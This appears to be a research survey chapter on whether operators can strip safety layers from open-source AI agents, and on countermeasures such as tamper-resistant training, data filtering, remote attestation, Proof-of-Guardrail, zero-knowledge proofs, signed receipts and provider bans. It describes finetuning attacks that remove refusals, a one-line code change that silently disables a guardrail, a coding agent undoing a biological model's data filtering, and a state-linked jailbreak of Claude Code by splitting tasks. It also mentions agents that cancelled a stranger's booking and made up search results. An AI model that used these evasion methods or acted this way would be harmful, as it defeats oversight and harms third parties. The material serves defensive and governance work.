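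On most personal computers, the owner can turn such a check off or add their own keys. An operator whose device is locked can run a stripped fork on another computer. The hardware check restrains the operator only if the agent needs something that does not work on other computers.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) discuss hardware locking, which ties a model to specific secure chips. They expect the infrastructure to be difficult to build for an open-weight ecosystem that keeps changing, and they expect many developers to lack access to the special hardware. They think hardware locking would at best improve safety in niche applications. The model would also no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, since users couldn't run it wherever they liked. Device makers may also have to respect open-source licences that limit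 this kind of locking.

Casper and colleagues consider two other ways of making a downloaded model incomplete. A developer could keep some of the model's layers on a company server, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and communicating with the server causes delays. Alternatively, the developer could release the model in encrypted form and keep the ability to encrypt inputs for it. Current encryption methods handle models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than the billions in large language models.

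Under a proposal from an online forum, graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, would load only models that have a safety certificate. This is similar to how browsers warn users about websites without a valid certificate. The proposer suggests building the check into Nvidia's closed-source software, which newer chips can't run without.

The proposer also raises several objections. It is unclear who would issue the certificates, and nobody can yet determine reliably whether a model is safe. A certificate might therefore show only that the weights match the developer's release. Requiring one would then shut out researchers and hobbyists who retrain models for harmless purposes, so the proposer suggests limiting the rule to the most powerful models. Nvidia would also have little commercial reason to restrict what its customers can run.

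Software supplied with a GPU still runs on the operator's machine, so the check would be secure only if the chip itself enforced it, which is impossible for chips already sold. A GPU processes a model as large tables of numbers, like the data in a weather forecast, so a rule limited to powerful models would need a way to recognise disguised ones. Most importantly for agents, the certificate would cover the weights and not the harness, so a fork with its safety layers removed would pass if it ran an unaltered, certified model.

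### Safeguards trained into the weights

An operator can retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing requests, although they can't delete its trained refusals as they would a plugin. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make such retraining difficult. Researchers often measure resistance in training steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights are adjusted slightly.

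Two well-known attempts date from 2024. RepNoise trained models to turn their internal representation of harmful text into something close to random noise. TAR simulated attacks during training and adjusted the model to withstand them. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) cites later work that got round both with minor changes to the attack's settings. Casper and colleagues say this pattern is common. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

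Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried up to 40 configurations of each attack and excluded those that reduced a model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. They graded answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with more compliant and useful answers scoring higher. Every model scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack. Adding TAR to a model lowered this score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the original.

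A defence that works against a weak attack can fail against a stronger one. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against an attack limited to 64 steps and a small share of harmful data. On the model Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, no version of the defences they tuned this way kept the score below 0.82.

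A newer method, PATCHER, does better by simulating longer attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes how it alternates between attack and defence. First it retrains a copy of the model on harmful examples and records the resulting change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the original weights, $\theta$, to minimise

$$\alpha\, L(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta),$$

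where $L$ is the error on safe answers and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards weights that still give safe answers after the attack. Reusing the same $\delta$ for many training steps keeps the cost down.

In the main tests, on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, attacks on PATCHER succeeded between 16% and 71% of the time, depending on the harmful data and the test questions. With one set of harmful data, PATCHER cut the success rate on a standard test to 18%, from 56% with ordinary safety training. With another, it cut the rate only from 76% to 71%. An attacker can choose the data, so the smaller improvement better indicates what a determined operator would face.

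Another forum proposal also relies on refusals. An attacker can split a harmful job into steps that look innocent separately, such as finding a password file and then uploading a file. A hosted provider may recognise the pattern from its records, but a local model starts each step afresh. Under the proposal, the model would hide a note about the user's apparent aim in its output, for instance in the spacing of the code it writes. When the attacker feeds that output into the next step, the model would read the note and refuse.

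In a small trial with two hosted OpenAI models, the proposer found that such notes led to more or earlier refusals, but the notes were in plain text and the trial didn't include an open-weight model. One commenter objected that attackers could use another model to reword each output, which would erase a hidden note. An operator could also retrain the model to ignore the notes. The proposal might therefore catch careless attackers, but it wouldn't make the refusals it relies on harder to remove.

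### Models that never learned

A model can't reveal dangerous knowledge it never learned. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological weapons. One filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the main training set. A more selective version used a small language model to review some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training and had no observed effect on unrelated abilities.

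The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The earlier defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested for comparison withstood less than a tenth as much. Still, 300 million tokens is a tiny amount next to the 550 billion used in the original training.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by making models worse at a subject during training. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, and after every 50 training steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. For comparison, they filtered another model's data and applied a standard "unlearning" method after training. They then counted how many tokens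 of medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

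Suppression helped more as the models grew, and for the largest one it multiplied the retraining needed by 20. But that was still only two million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the text used to train that model. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer specialist questions, an ability that may take much longer to relearn.

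Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of retraining may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, although an attacker also has to find suitable data. Coding agents reduce the skill required. Righetti and colleagues tested this on Evo 2, an open model of genetic sequences whose developers had left certain viruses out of its training data. Filtering training data is the usual safeguard for such models, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Claude Code to retrain Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had left out. This took one weekend and cost about $760, and Claude never refused.

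The model clearly improved on the sequences it had trained on. It also seemed to improve on similar sequences it hadn't seen, but that improvement was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues consider the practical risk low because better public models already exist. An engineer with the right experience also isn't a typical novice. Righetti and colleagues still warn that safeguards that depend on coding being hard may not last.

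O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt. This is a particular weakness in agents, because an agent with a search tool can put the information there itself. Circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, helped against this. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with information supplied in the prompt.

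Casper and colleagues conclude from recent studies that filtering can durably remove knowledge of whole scientific fields, but doesn't durably instil habits such as refusing harmful requests. Many of the actions safety hooks block need no specialist knowledge. Deleting an inbox, publishing an attack on a volunteer and cancelling a stranger's gym booking all use skills people want a personal assistant to have.

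## Proving which safeguard ran

The fourth premise of the fork-and-strip argument is that the agent doesn't need the cooperation of anyone who checks for the safeguard. Outsiders who wanted to check would need evidence the operator can't fabricate, because a stripped fork can still report that all its safeguards are on.

Such evidence can support three claims that are easy to confuse: that a file came from a particular publisher, that a particular program is running now, or that a particular output passed a particular check. An operator can keep a genuine, signed copy of OpenClaw on a machine and run a stripped fork beside it, so a valid signature on the file doesn't show which program is running.

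### Where a file came from

A publisher's signature on a release shows that the holder of the publisher's key approved that exact file. If a distributor removes an agent's safety layer and passes the result off as the original, the publisher's signature won't match the altered file. But a signature doesn't show what the file contains. A publisher could sign a program that differs from its published source code, either deliberately or because an intruder tampered with the machine that compiled it.

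Build provenance deals with part of this problem. It is a signed statement, usually from an automated build service, that identifies the source code and build instructions used to produce a file. Users who trust the build service can use it to trace a download back to code that people can read.

Publishers can also record signatures and provenance statements in a transparency log, a public record that allows additions but not deletions. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, gives Sigstore's Rekor as an example and explains that independent witnesses also sign such logs. This makes it hard for a publisher to show one victim a different release from the one everyone else sees.

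A reproducible build removes the need to trust the build service. Compiling the same source code twice often produces slightly different files, for instance because the compiler includes the date or a folder name. If developers eliminate these differences, anyone can compile the code and compare the resulting file's hash with that of the official file.

All these methods help people who install an agent themselves. Someone who chats with an agent on another person's server never receives the file.

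### Which program is running

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program a machine is running, using a statement signed by the machine's hardware. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE). *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a TEE as a hardware-isolated region of a machine whose memory even the operating system can't read. The hardware also keeps a measurement, typically a hash, of the code and data loaded there. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are two common TEEs.

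Suppose a bank wants to know whether a customer's agent is running a version it has approved. The bank is the relying party, meaning it checks the proof before granting access. It sends the agent's machine a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The processor produces a report containing the measurement and the nonce, and signs it with a key that the machine's owner can't extract. The bank then checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the measurement is on its list, and that the nonce is the one it sent. The nonce stops an operator from reusing a report recorded before they stripped the agent's safety layers. *EnclaveX* (2026) applies the same procedure to Intel and AMD machines and to graphics processors.

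Local self-checks are weak because the operator controls the program that compares the hashes. Here the bank's computer compares them instead. The operator can still edit the harness, but that changes the measurement, and editing the report invalidates its signature.

The bank still has to know what the measurement means. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, cites the point that attestation evidence is only as useful as the relying party's ability to interpret it. A hash is useless to a bank that doesn't know which program produces it. If the build is reproducible, the bank can compile the public source code and compute the expected measurement itself. Otherwise it must take the developer's word for what the program contains.

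A measurement also describes a program as it was when it loaded, and its behaviour may change later. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) therefore proposes AEGIS, a system for agents on supercomputers. AEGIS attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. Zou and colleagues want agents to attest to each other, as part of an identity that links each agent to its builder, the code it runs and whoever authorised it.

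### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues use attestation to prove that a particular response went through a particular guardrail. Their system, Proof-of-Guardrail, works as follows:

1. The developer loads a wrapper program, $f$, into a TEE. It contains an open-source guardrail and its settings. The hardware computes the measurement $m$, a hash of $f$.
2. The developer then adds their own agent, including its private prompts. Because it arrives after the measurement, it doesn't affect $m$ and can stay secret.
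3. A user sends a message, $x$. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail to the message, the tool calls and the output, and produces a response, $r$.
4. The wrapper computes a commitment to the message and the response, $d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$, and requests an attestation document. The platform signs a document containing $m$ and $d$.
5. The user receives the response and the signed document.

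The user, or a program acting for them, then makes three checks. The signature must trace back to the TEE's provider, which shows that real TEE hardware issued the document. The measurement in the document must match the expected measurement of the open-source wrapper. The message the user sent and the response they received, hashed together, must equal $d$. The user can make these checks without contacting the developer or accessing the agent.

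Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE that customers rent as part of a cloud machine. Inside the enclave, OpenClaw can reach a language model only through a local proxy server, which passes its requests to GPT-5.1 and applies the guardrail to everything that goes through. The guardrail therefore sits between the agent and the model it needs. To remove the guardrail, a developer has to change the wrapper, which changes the measurement.

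The user can take the expected measurement from the developer's released image or, as Jin and colleagues explain on their project page, reproduce it from the source code. In their demonstration, users compare only the hash of the application code. The document also includes the hash of the whole enclave image, which a careful user would compare too, because an altered operating system inside the enclave could interfere with an unaltered guardrail.

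### One changed line

Suppose the wrapper contains these lines, in invented and simplified code:

```
verdict = guardrail(response)
if verdict == UNSAFE:
    return "I can't help with that."
return response
```

A developer wants to keep advertising the guardrail without letting it block any responses, so they change the second line to `if False:`. The guardrail still runs and produces a verdict, but the program ignores the verdict and returns every response.

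Suppose the published measurement begins with 4be1 and the altered program's measurement begins with c07a. A user who asks for proof receives a document with a valid signature and a correct commitment, but the proof fails because the measurement doesn't match the published one.

The developer could replace c07a with 4be1 in the document, but that would invalidate the signature. They could send a genuine document from before the change, but it would commit to an earlier response. They could also start an unaltered copy of the wrapper and try to use it to attest to the new response, but that copy would apply the guardrail first.

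Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. Verification caught altered guardrail code in 10 of 10 attempts, a changed byte in the attestation document in 100 of 100, and an altered response in 100 of 100. Working hashes and signatures should catch all such changes, so the tests mainly confirm that the programmers assembled the parts correctly. The researchers didn't attack the enclave or try to bypass the guardrail from inside it.

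### What the proof costs

Running inside the TEE slowed the agent by 25% to 38%, because the enclave has to encrypt data and send network traffic through proxies. Jin and colleagues measured two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a tool that looks up an answer's factual claims on the web.

| Step | Inside the TEE | Ordinary machine | Increase |
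|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Response to the same messages | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Response to factual questions | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

The percentages are rough because individual times varied widely. Producing the attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. Users of a chatbot that already takes two seconds to answer would not notice the delay from the proof itself.

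The rent rises more steeply, from about $8 a month for a small machine that can run OpenClaw without a TEE ($0.0104 an hour) to about $140 for the cloud machine that ran the enclave ($0.192 an hour). The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to hold its whole operating system and all its software in memory. A company could easily afford this, but a hobbyist with a free Telegram bot might not want to pay for it.

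### Proof of execution is not proof of safety

The guardrails in these tests made many mistakes. On unsafe messages, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.54, meaning that it caught 54% of them, and a precision of 0.59, meaning that 59% of the messages it flagged really were unsafe. The usual combined score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.59 \times 0.54}{0.59 + 0.54} \approx 0.56,$$

where 1 would be perfect.

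A valid proof shows that the guardrail let the response through, but it doesn't guarantee that the response is safe or true. The most important thing for the user is therefore how often the guardrail lets through something bad. In tests, 13% of the items that Llama Guard 3 classified as safe were unsafe, and 26% of the items that Loki accepted as factual were not. These rates depend on the test data, and ordinary conversations probably contain far less unsafe material.

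A malicious developer can also jailbreak the guardrail, since it has to be open source for users to recompute its measurement. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

### Gaps around the enclave

The hardware measures the guardrail but not the developer's agent, which runs in the same enclave. If the agent could run arbitrary commands there, it might switch off the guardrail after the measurement, and the document would still appear valid. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only prompts and other material that the enclave won't execute. That suits a bot that gives financial advice, but it would seriously restrict OpenClaw as most people use it, since much of its appeal is that it can run shell commands and load plugins.

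Their demonstration, in which the agent itself can decide to offer an attestation, has another gap. The commitment covers only the response, $d = \mathrm{Hash}(r)$, not the user's message $x$. A dishonest developer could ask the agent a harmless question, obtain an attested "Yes, that sounds sensible", and present it as the answer to whether someone should put all their savings into a new cryptocurrency. The full design prevents this by including $x$ in the hash.

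The attestation also covers only what runs inside the enclave. In the experiments, Llama Guard 3 ran outside it, behind a commercial service called OpenRouter. The proof therefore shows that the wrapper requested a verdict from OpenRouter and was written to follow it, but not that OpenRouter ran the model it advertises. The wrapper can verify that it is connected to the genuine service, but Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust that service. A guardrail small enough to run inside the enclave would avoid the problem.

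More importantly for agents, the developer can act outside the enclave. They could run an attested bot that answers politely, alongside a fork without the safety layers that uses the same email account to harass people. The bot's attestation documents would all be genuine, but they wouldn't cover the fork's emails.

Finally, the verifier has to trust whoever makes and runs the hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) says this includes trusting the chip vendor's root keys, its firmware, and its resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. With Nitro Enclaves, the verifier trusts Amazon to measure programs correctly and protect the signing keys. Since 2025, researchers have published attacks that defeat the protections of widely used TEEs when the attacker has physical access to the machine. A developer who rents a cloud machine doesn't normally have that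 access, but an operator who attests with a server at home does, so a cautious relying party might accept attestations only from large data centres.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics to convince someone that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing its private inputs. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), trusted execution environments (TEEs) are fast but require the verifier to trust the chip maker, while cryptographic proofs avoid that trust but take far more computation to produce.

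Proofs of simple rules are already cheap. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent that must show that a client's order is within a limit, $L$, without revealing its amount, $v$. The agent publishes a commitment

$$C = vG + sH,$$

where $G$ and $H$ are public constants and $s$ is a random number that hides $v$. Anyone can then compute

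$$LG - C = (L - v)G - sH,$$

which is a commitment to the unused part of the limit, $L - v$. The agent proves that this hidden number lies between 0 and $2^{32}$. If the order exceeded the limit, $L - v$ would be negative and no valid proof would exist. Making the proof took 6.2 milliseconds on one ordinary cloud processor, and checking it took 1.0. The proof was 608 bytes long.

Language models need billions of operations for each token, so proving their output is much harder. *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey from May 2026, cites a system that took 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, from March 2026, proposes using tool receipts for agents instead, which require less computation.

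Proofs have become much faster to generate since then. FlashProve, which Anthropic and its collaborators released in November 2026, can prove that a reply came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second, so the same task takes roughly nine seconds of processor time.

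| System | Model | Speed on one GPU | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | About 44 tokens per second | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 tokens per second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove slightly different things, so their speeds aren't directly comparable. Attestable is commercial, and its makers haven't published the code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* gives its limit as 16,000 tokens, which the company calls temporary.

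Proving an inference still takes much more computation than running the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times the normal GPU time, or 94 times at the heaviest load. Checking one proof takes 17 seconds on a 24-thread processor. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a cost of 6.4 cents to prove a 4,096-token request. That would be acceptable for approving a large payment, but an agent that makes hundreds of model calls in an afternoon would spend tens of dollars on proofs alone. Sable's proof also isn't zero-knowledge, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

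FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and an agent's prompt, with its instructions, tool descriptions and earlier conversation, is often longer. By default, each proof covers only one token of the reply, according to Solberg, although an optional setting covers every token with a less strict check. Both systems also produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't always behave like the original. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions.

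### Proving the model or proving the check

These systems identify which model wrote a text. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a verification workshop, describes this as feasible with current methods and commercially useful, for example to show that a company is still serving the model that outside evaluators tested. But an operator who strips the harness and keeps the model could pass such a test every time.

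If a guardrail is itself a language model, a developer could use the same methods to prove that it produced a given verdict. They would also have to prove that the harness acted on the verdict, since the altered program in the example above ran the guardrail and ignored its verdict. Zero-knowledge virtual machines, which can produce proofs about ordinary programs, could in principle cover this step. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) reports that one system takes about 120 seconds to prove an agent's full model run in this way. The paper's own method is about 690 times faster, but it proves only that the agent's recorded output closely matches a later rerun, and only to one chosen auditor.

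Song's FlashProve-Next comes closer to covering an agent's safety instructions. The provider publishes a commitment to the model and its hidden prompts, so it could prove that a prompt containing those instructions was in use. To save time, the system checks only a random sample of the computation. At the default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the committed work, or replace just under half of the reply's tokens, and still pass.

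A relying party could instead ask for proof about the action rather than the safeguard. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which the recipient of an action publishes a policy, and the agent must supply a short proof that the action satisfies it. A bank that required proof that a payment was within its limit wouldn't need to know whether the agent was OpenClaw, a stripped fork or a new program, because none of them could produce a valid proof for a payment above the limit. This is probably the best use of zero-knowledge proofs against stripped forks, but it works only for rules that people can state exactly, which include a payment limit but not a ban on harassing volunteers.

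The proof must also refer to the real action. Gopalakrishna points out that a proof about a committed number doesn't show that the number matches the official record. He proposes tying each proof to an attestation of the program that read the record, which so far has worked with a simulated attestation authority. Gopalakrishna adds that "no proof system constrains an endpoint that remains reachable without one", so proofs wouldn't protect a bank that also accepted payments without them.

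### Signed receipts

A signed receipt records a single action so that people can check it afterwards. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification, requires each receipt to name the tool and its parameters, the person and the agent involved, the decision, the policy that led to it, and the outcome. Receipts take little computation to produce because they need only a hash and a signature, and they can record that a check ran before a particular action.

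How much a receipt proves depends on who signed it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, the agent's harness signs a receipt for every tool call with a key that the language model can't reach. If the model's output includes three emails from a search that never ran, the missing receipt shows that the result was made up. But the operator can reach the key and sign anything. Song's objection to receipts from model providers, that each is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect", also applies to receipts that an operator can sign.

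A separate program can sign instead, but this helps little if the operator runs that program too. *Proof of Execution* (2026) proposes certificates for actions that pass through a controlled gateway and proves that the certificates are hard to forge. However, the bound on an attacker's chance of success includes terms for deployment failures, which a hostile operator who deploys the system can presumably cause at will. Figuera surveyed existing receipt formats for agents and found that most place the signing key on the operator's side.

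In Figuera's own protocol, Sello, the service that receives the agent's request holds the signing key. Sello is meant for owners whose agents run on someone else's servers. The agent presents an authorisation token that contains the owner's public encryption key. The token is signed by its issuer, so the agent can't substitute another key. The service handles the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of the input and output. It then encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it and adds it to a public transparency log. The owner finds the receipts in the log and decrypts them.

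Neither the agent nor its operator can forge such a receipt without the service's key. If the booking site in the Australian gym case had used the protocol, the owner could have found a record of the cancellation even if the agent had deleted its own history. But the receipt would record only the action, so a stripped fork and the original would get the same receipt for the same request.

Figuera acknowledges the protocol's other limits. An agent that makes no request to a participating service leaves no receipt, so files it deletes on its own machine wouldn't appear in the log. A service could conspire with the operator to sign a false record. Services also currently have no reason to issue receipts, since they would bear the cost while the agent's owner got most of the benefit.

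### Agents that offer no proof

Attestation can confirm that an agent is running an approved program, but it can't identify a stripped fork. An agent without a valid attestation may be stripped, or it may be an ordinary OpenClaw installation on a laptop whose owner doesn't know about enclaves. At present, the ordinary installation is usually far more likely, so a missing attestation is weak evidence of stripping. It would be stronger evidence if most honest operators supplied attestations.

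Jin and colleagues expect that in a market where users trust nobody, a developer who can prove which guardrail runs will attract more users, and that this can outweigh the higher rent. Users also gain, because they don't have to rely on the developer's word.

An operator who wants a stripped fork to send abuse to strangers doesn't need their trust. The operator can run the fork on their own computer with a local model, and its messages will arrive without proof of which safeguard ran, as nearly all messages do. This would hinder the operator only if the delivery service rejected messages without that proof.

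## Controls held by model providers, online services and distributors

Only those who supply something an agent needs can refuse to serve a fork whose safety layers have been removed. Most agents need a model, accounts on websites, and a source of code and plugins. The companies that provide these know different things about the agent and can block it in different ways.

| Who | What they can see | What they can refuse | How a fork can do without them |
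|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, proposed actions, results, account details | A reply or the whole account | Another provider or a downloaded model |
| Website or online service | The requests it receives | An action, a login or an account | Another service, or a browser that looks like a person's |
| Issuer of credentials | Which app wants access, and to what | A token, or some of its powers | The operator's own app registration |
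| Plugin registry | Uploads and downloads | A plugin, or a client that asks for one | A local folder or another registry |
| Code host or app store | Published code and its publisher | Hosting or listing the code | Another host or a private copy |

### What a model provider can check

The provider of a hosted model is best placed to see what an agent is about to do, because every tool call starts as text on the provider's servers. It can read a proposed deletion and withhold it before it reaches the harness. This check works like a safety hook, but it runs on a machine the operator doesn't control, so removing the hooks from the harness doesn't affect it.

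Providers already run checks of this sort. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, covers people who use Anthropic's own apps, companies that use Claude through the API, and the end users of those companies' products. It describes real-time safeguards that can block an output, and monitoring that can lead to a warning, slower service or a closed account. In early 2025, Anthropic published tests of classifiers, which are models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. Out of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals in ordinary use rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

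A single request often looks innocent, so providers also watch how an account behaves over time. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had built a framework around Claude Code and used it against about thirty organisations. The attackers split the work into small technical tasks and told the model they were doing authorised security testing. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and closed the accounts over the next ten days as it investigated, but a few of the intrusions succeeded.

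The model provider knows little about the circumstances of an action. It can read a command to delete a folder without knowing whether the folder holds scratch files or someone's only copy of their photographs. It also can't tell whether a hook on the operator's machine checked the command. A hook that blocks a call usually sends a refusal message back to the model, so an account with no such messages might belong to an agent whose hooks were removed, but it might equally belong to one that never attempted anything its hooks would block. Provider checks are therefore best at catching conduct that is harmful whoever does it, such as writing malware. They can't replace a company's own rules, such as a ban on its agents emailing customers.

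A provider can also run the harness itself, as Anthropic does with Claude Managed Agents. The customer then has no copy of the harness to edit, so the second premise of the fork-and-strip argument is false here. But an operator who wants an agent without safety layers has no reason to choose this service.

### Recognising the client

Providers can also insist on a client they recognise. Anthropic and Google both did so in 2026, mainly because of money and computing capacity.

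Anthropic sells Claude by flat monthly subscription or through its API, where customers pay per token. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, let people use their Claude subscriptions by sending headers (labels attached to each request) that identified it as Claude Code. In January, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had begun blocking programs that did this. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said unauthorised programs caused bugs that Anthropic couldn't diagnose. Outside developers suspected that cost was the bigger reason. One estimated that a month of heavy use could consume over $1,000 of tokens at API prices, while the most expensive subscription cost $200.

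In February, Google also cut off people who used its Antigravity coding platform to run OpenClaw on Google's Gemini model. Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind called the use malicious and said it had slowed the service for others, but VentureBeat noted that Google didn't present it as a security issue. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Google restored the accounts on 27 February but kept the rule. Google's list of forbidden tools now includes OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code.

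Anthropic's subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw and similar tools in early April. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny explaining that they "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". OpenAI, by contrast, began letting ChatGPT subscribers use their plans in OpenClaw on 2 May. The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend* (2026) interprets this as a bet that new subscribers would bring in more than their agents cost to run.

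Anthropic then changed course and announced in May that it would bill third-party use separately from 15 June, as Zed (2026), the maker of a code editor, explained to its customers. Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June, and its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that third-party apps still draw on subscription limits. Yet Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids other developers from offering Claude.ai login in their products or routing requests through their users' subscriptions, and the company reserves the right to enforce this without notice. Developers have had trouble working out what is allowed. Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* describes an earlier change to the documentation that caused an uproar, after which Anthropic said that nothing had changed.

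Both companies left their paid APIs open throughout. An OpenClaw user who lost a subscription could buy an API key and connect the same harness, with or without its safety plugins. The restrictions made forks more expensive to run, but no provider required safety hooks for access.

Client recognition is also fairly easy to defeat unless hardware backs it up. A modified copy can send whatever the official client sends to identify itself, because the person who modified it has the official client's code. Anthropic's January measures targeted other programs posing as Claude Code. A copy of Claude Code that lacked only a permission check would be much harder to detect.

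Providers can look for indirect signs, such as missing telemetry, but this produces mistakes. In January, Anthropic's abuse filters automatically banned some users in error, and the company reversed the bans. In *I got banned in AntiGravity*, Mauricio_Thales told Google that OpenCode had never been connected to the banned account, and received a reply that restated the rule. Nobody outside Google can check the claim. In the forum thread *Gemini API Access Disabled (403 ToS) After Using OpenClaw Agent*, Google later announced that it would automatically unban every affected account.

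A ban works only if the provider can tell its customers apart. If a reseller serves hundreds of people through one account, closing the account cuts them all off without identifying any of them. Anthropic's November rules forbid reselling subscriptions through outside proxies and misrepresenting who the end users are, according to the Russian report *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026). If Anthropic can enforce these rules, someone banned for misuse will find it harder to return through a reseller.

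### Where provider control ends

None of these controls affects an operator who runs a downloaded model. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trail the most capable models by an average of three months on its index of general capability. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and found larger gaps of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't train on private questions, so the gap on private benchmarks may better show how the models handle unfamiliar work.

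An operator banned by every closed provider would therefore lose between three and ten months of progress. Much older models could already do most of what safety hooks block, such as deleting files or sending abusive messages. Open models can also do far more dangerous things. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

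The largest open models need expensive hardware. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer. Many operators will therefore rent access from a hosting company, which, like Anthropic, can read their requests and close their accounts. But anyone with enough hardware can host the same weights, so a banned customer can usually move to another host. Smaller models can run at home without a host.

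Righetti and colleagues, whose coding agent undid the data filtering in the biological model Evo 2, conclude that some controls should move outside the software. They recommend that developers verify who gets access to powerful biological models, and that governments require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. A DNA company can refuse an order for a dangerous virus no matter which model helped design it. Other services that agents use can similarly refuse requests.

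### Services on which agents act

A booking site can refuse a request even though it can't inspect the agent's harness. In the Australian gym case, the site could have checked that the person cancelling a reservation was the person who had made it, which would have stopped the agent's attempt. Similarly, a bank can limit payments, and an email service can issue a token that lets an agent read messages but not send them. These controls apply equally to the original agent and to a fork with its safety hooks removed.

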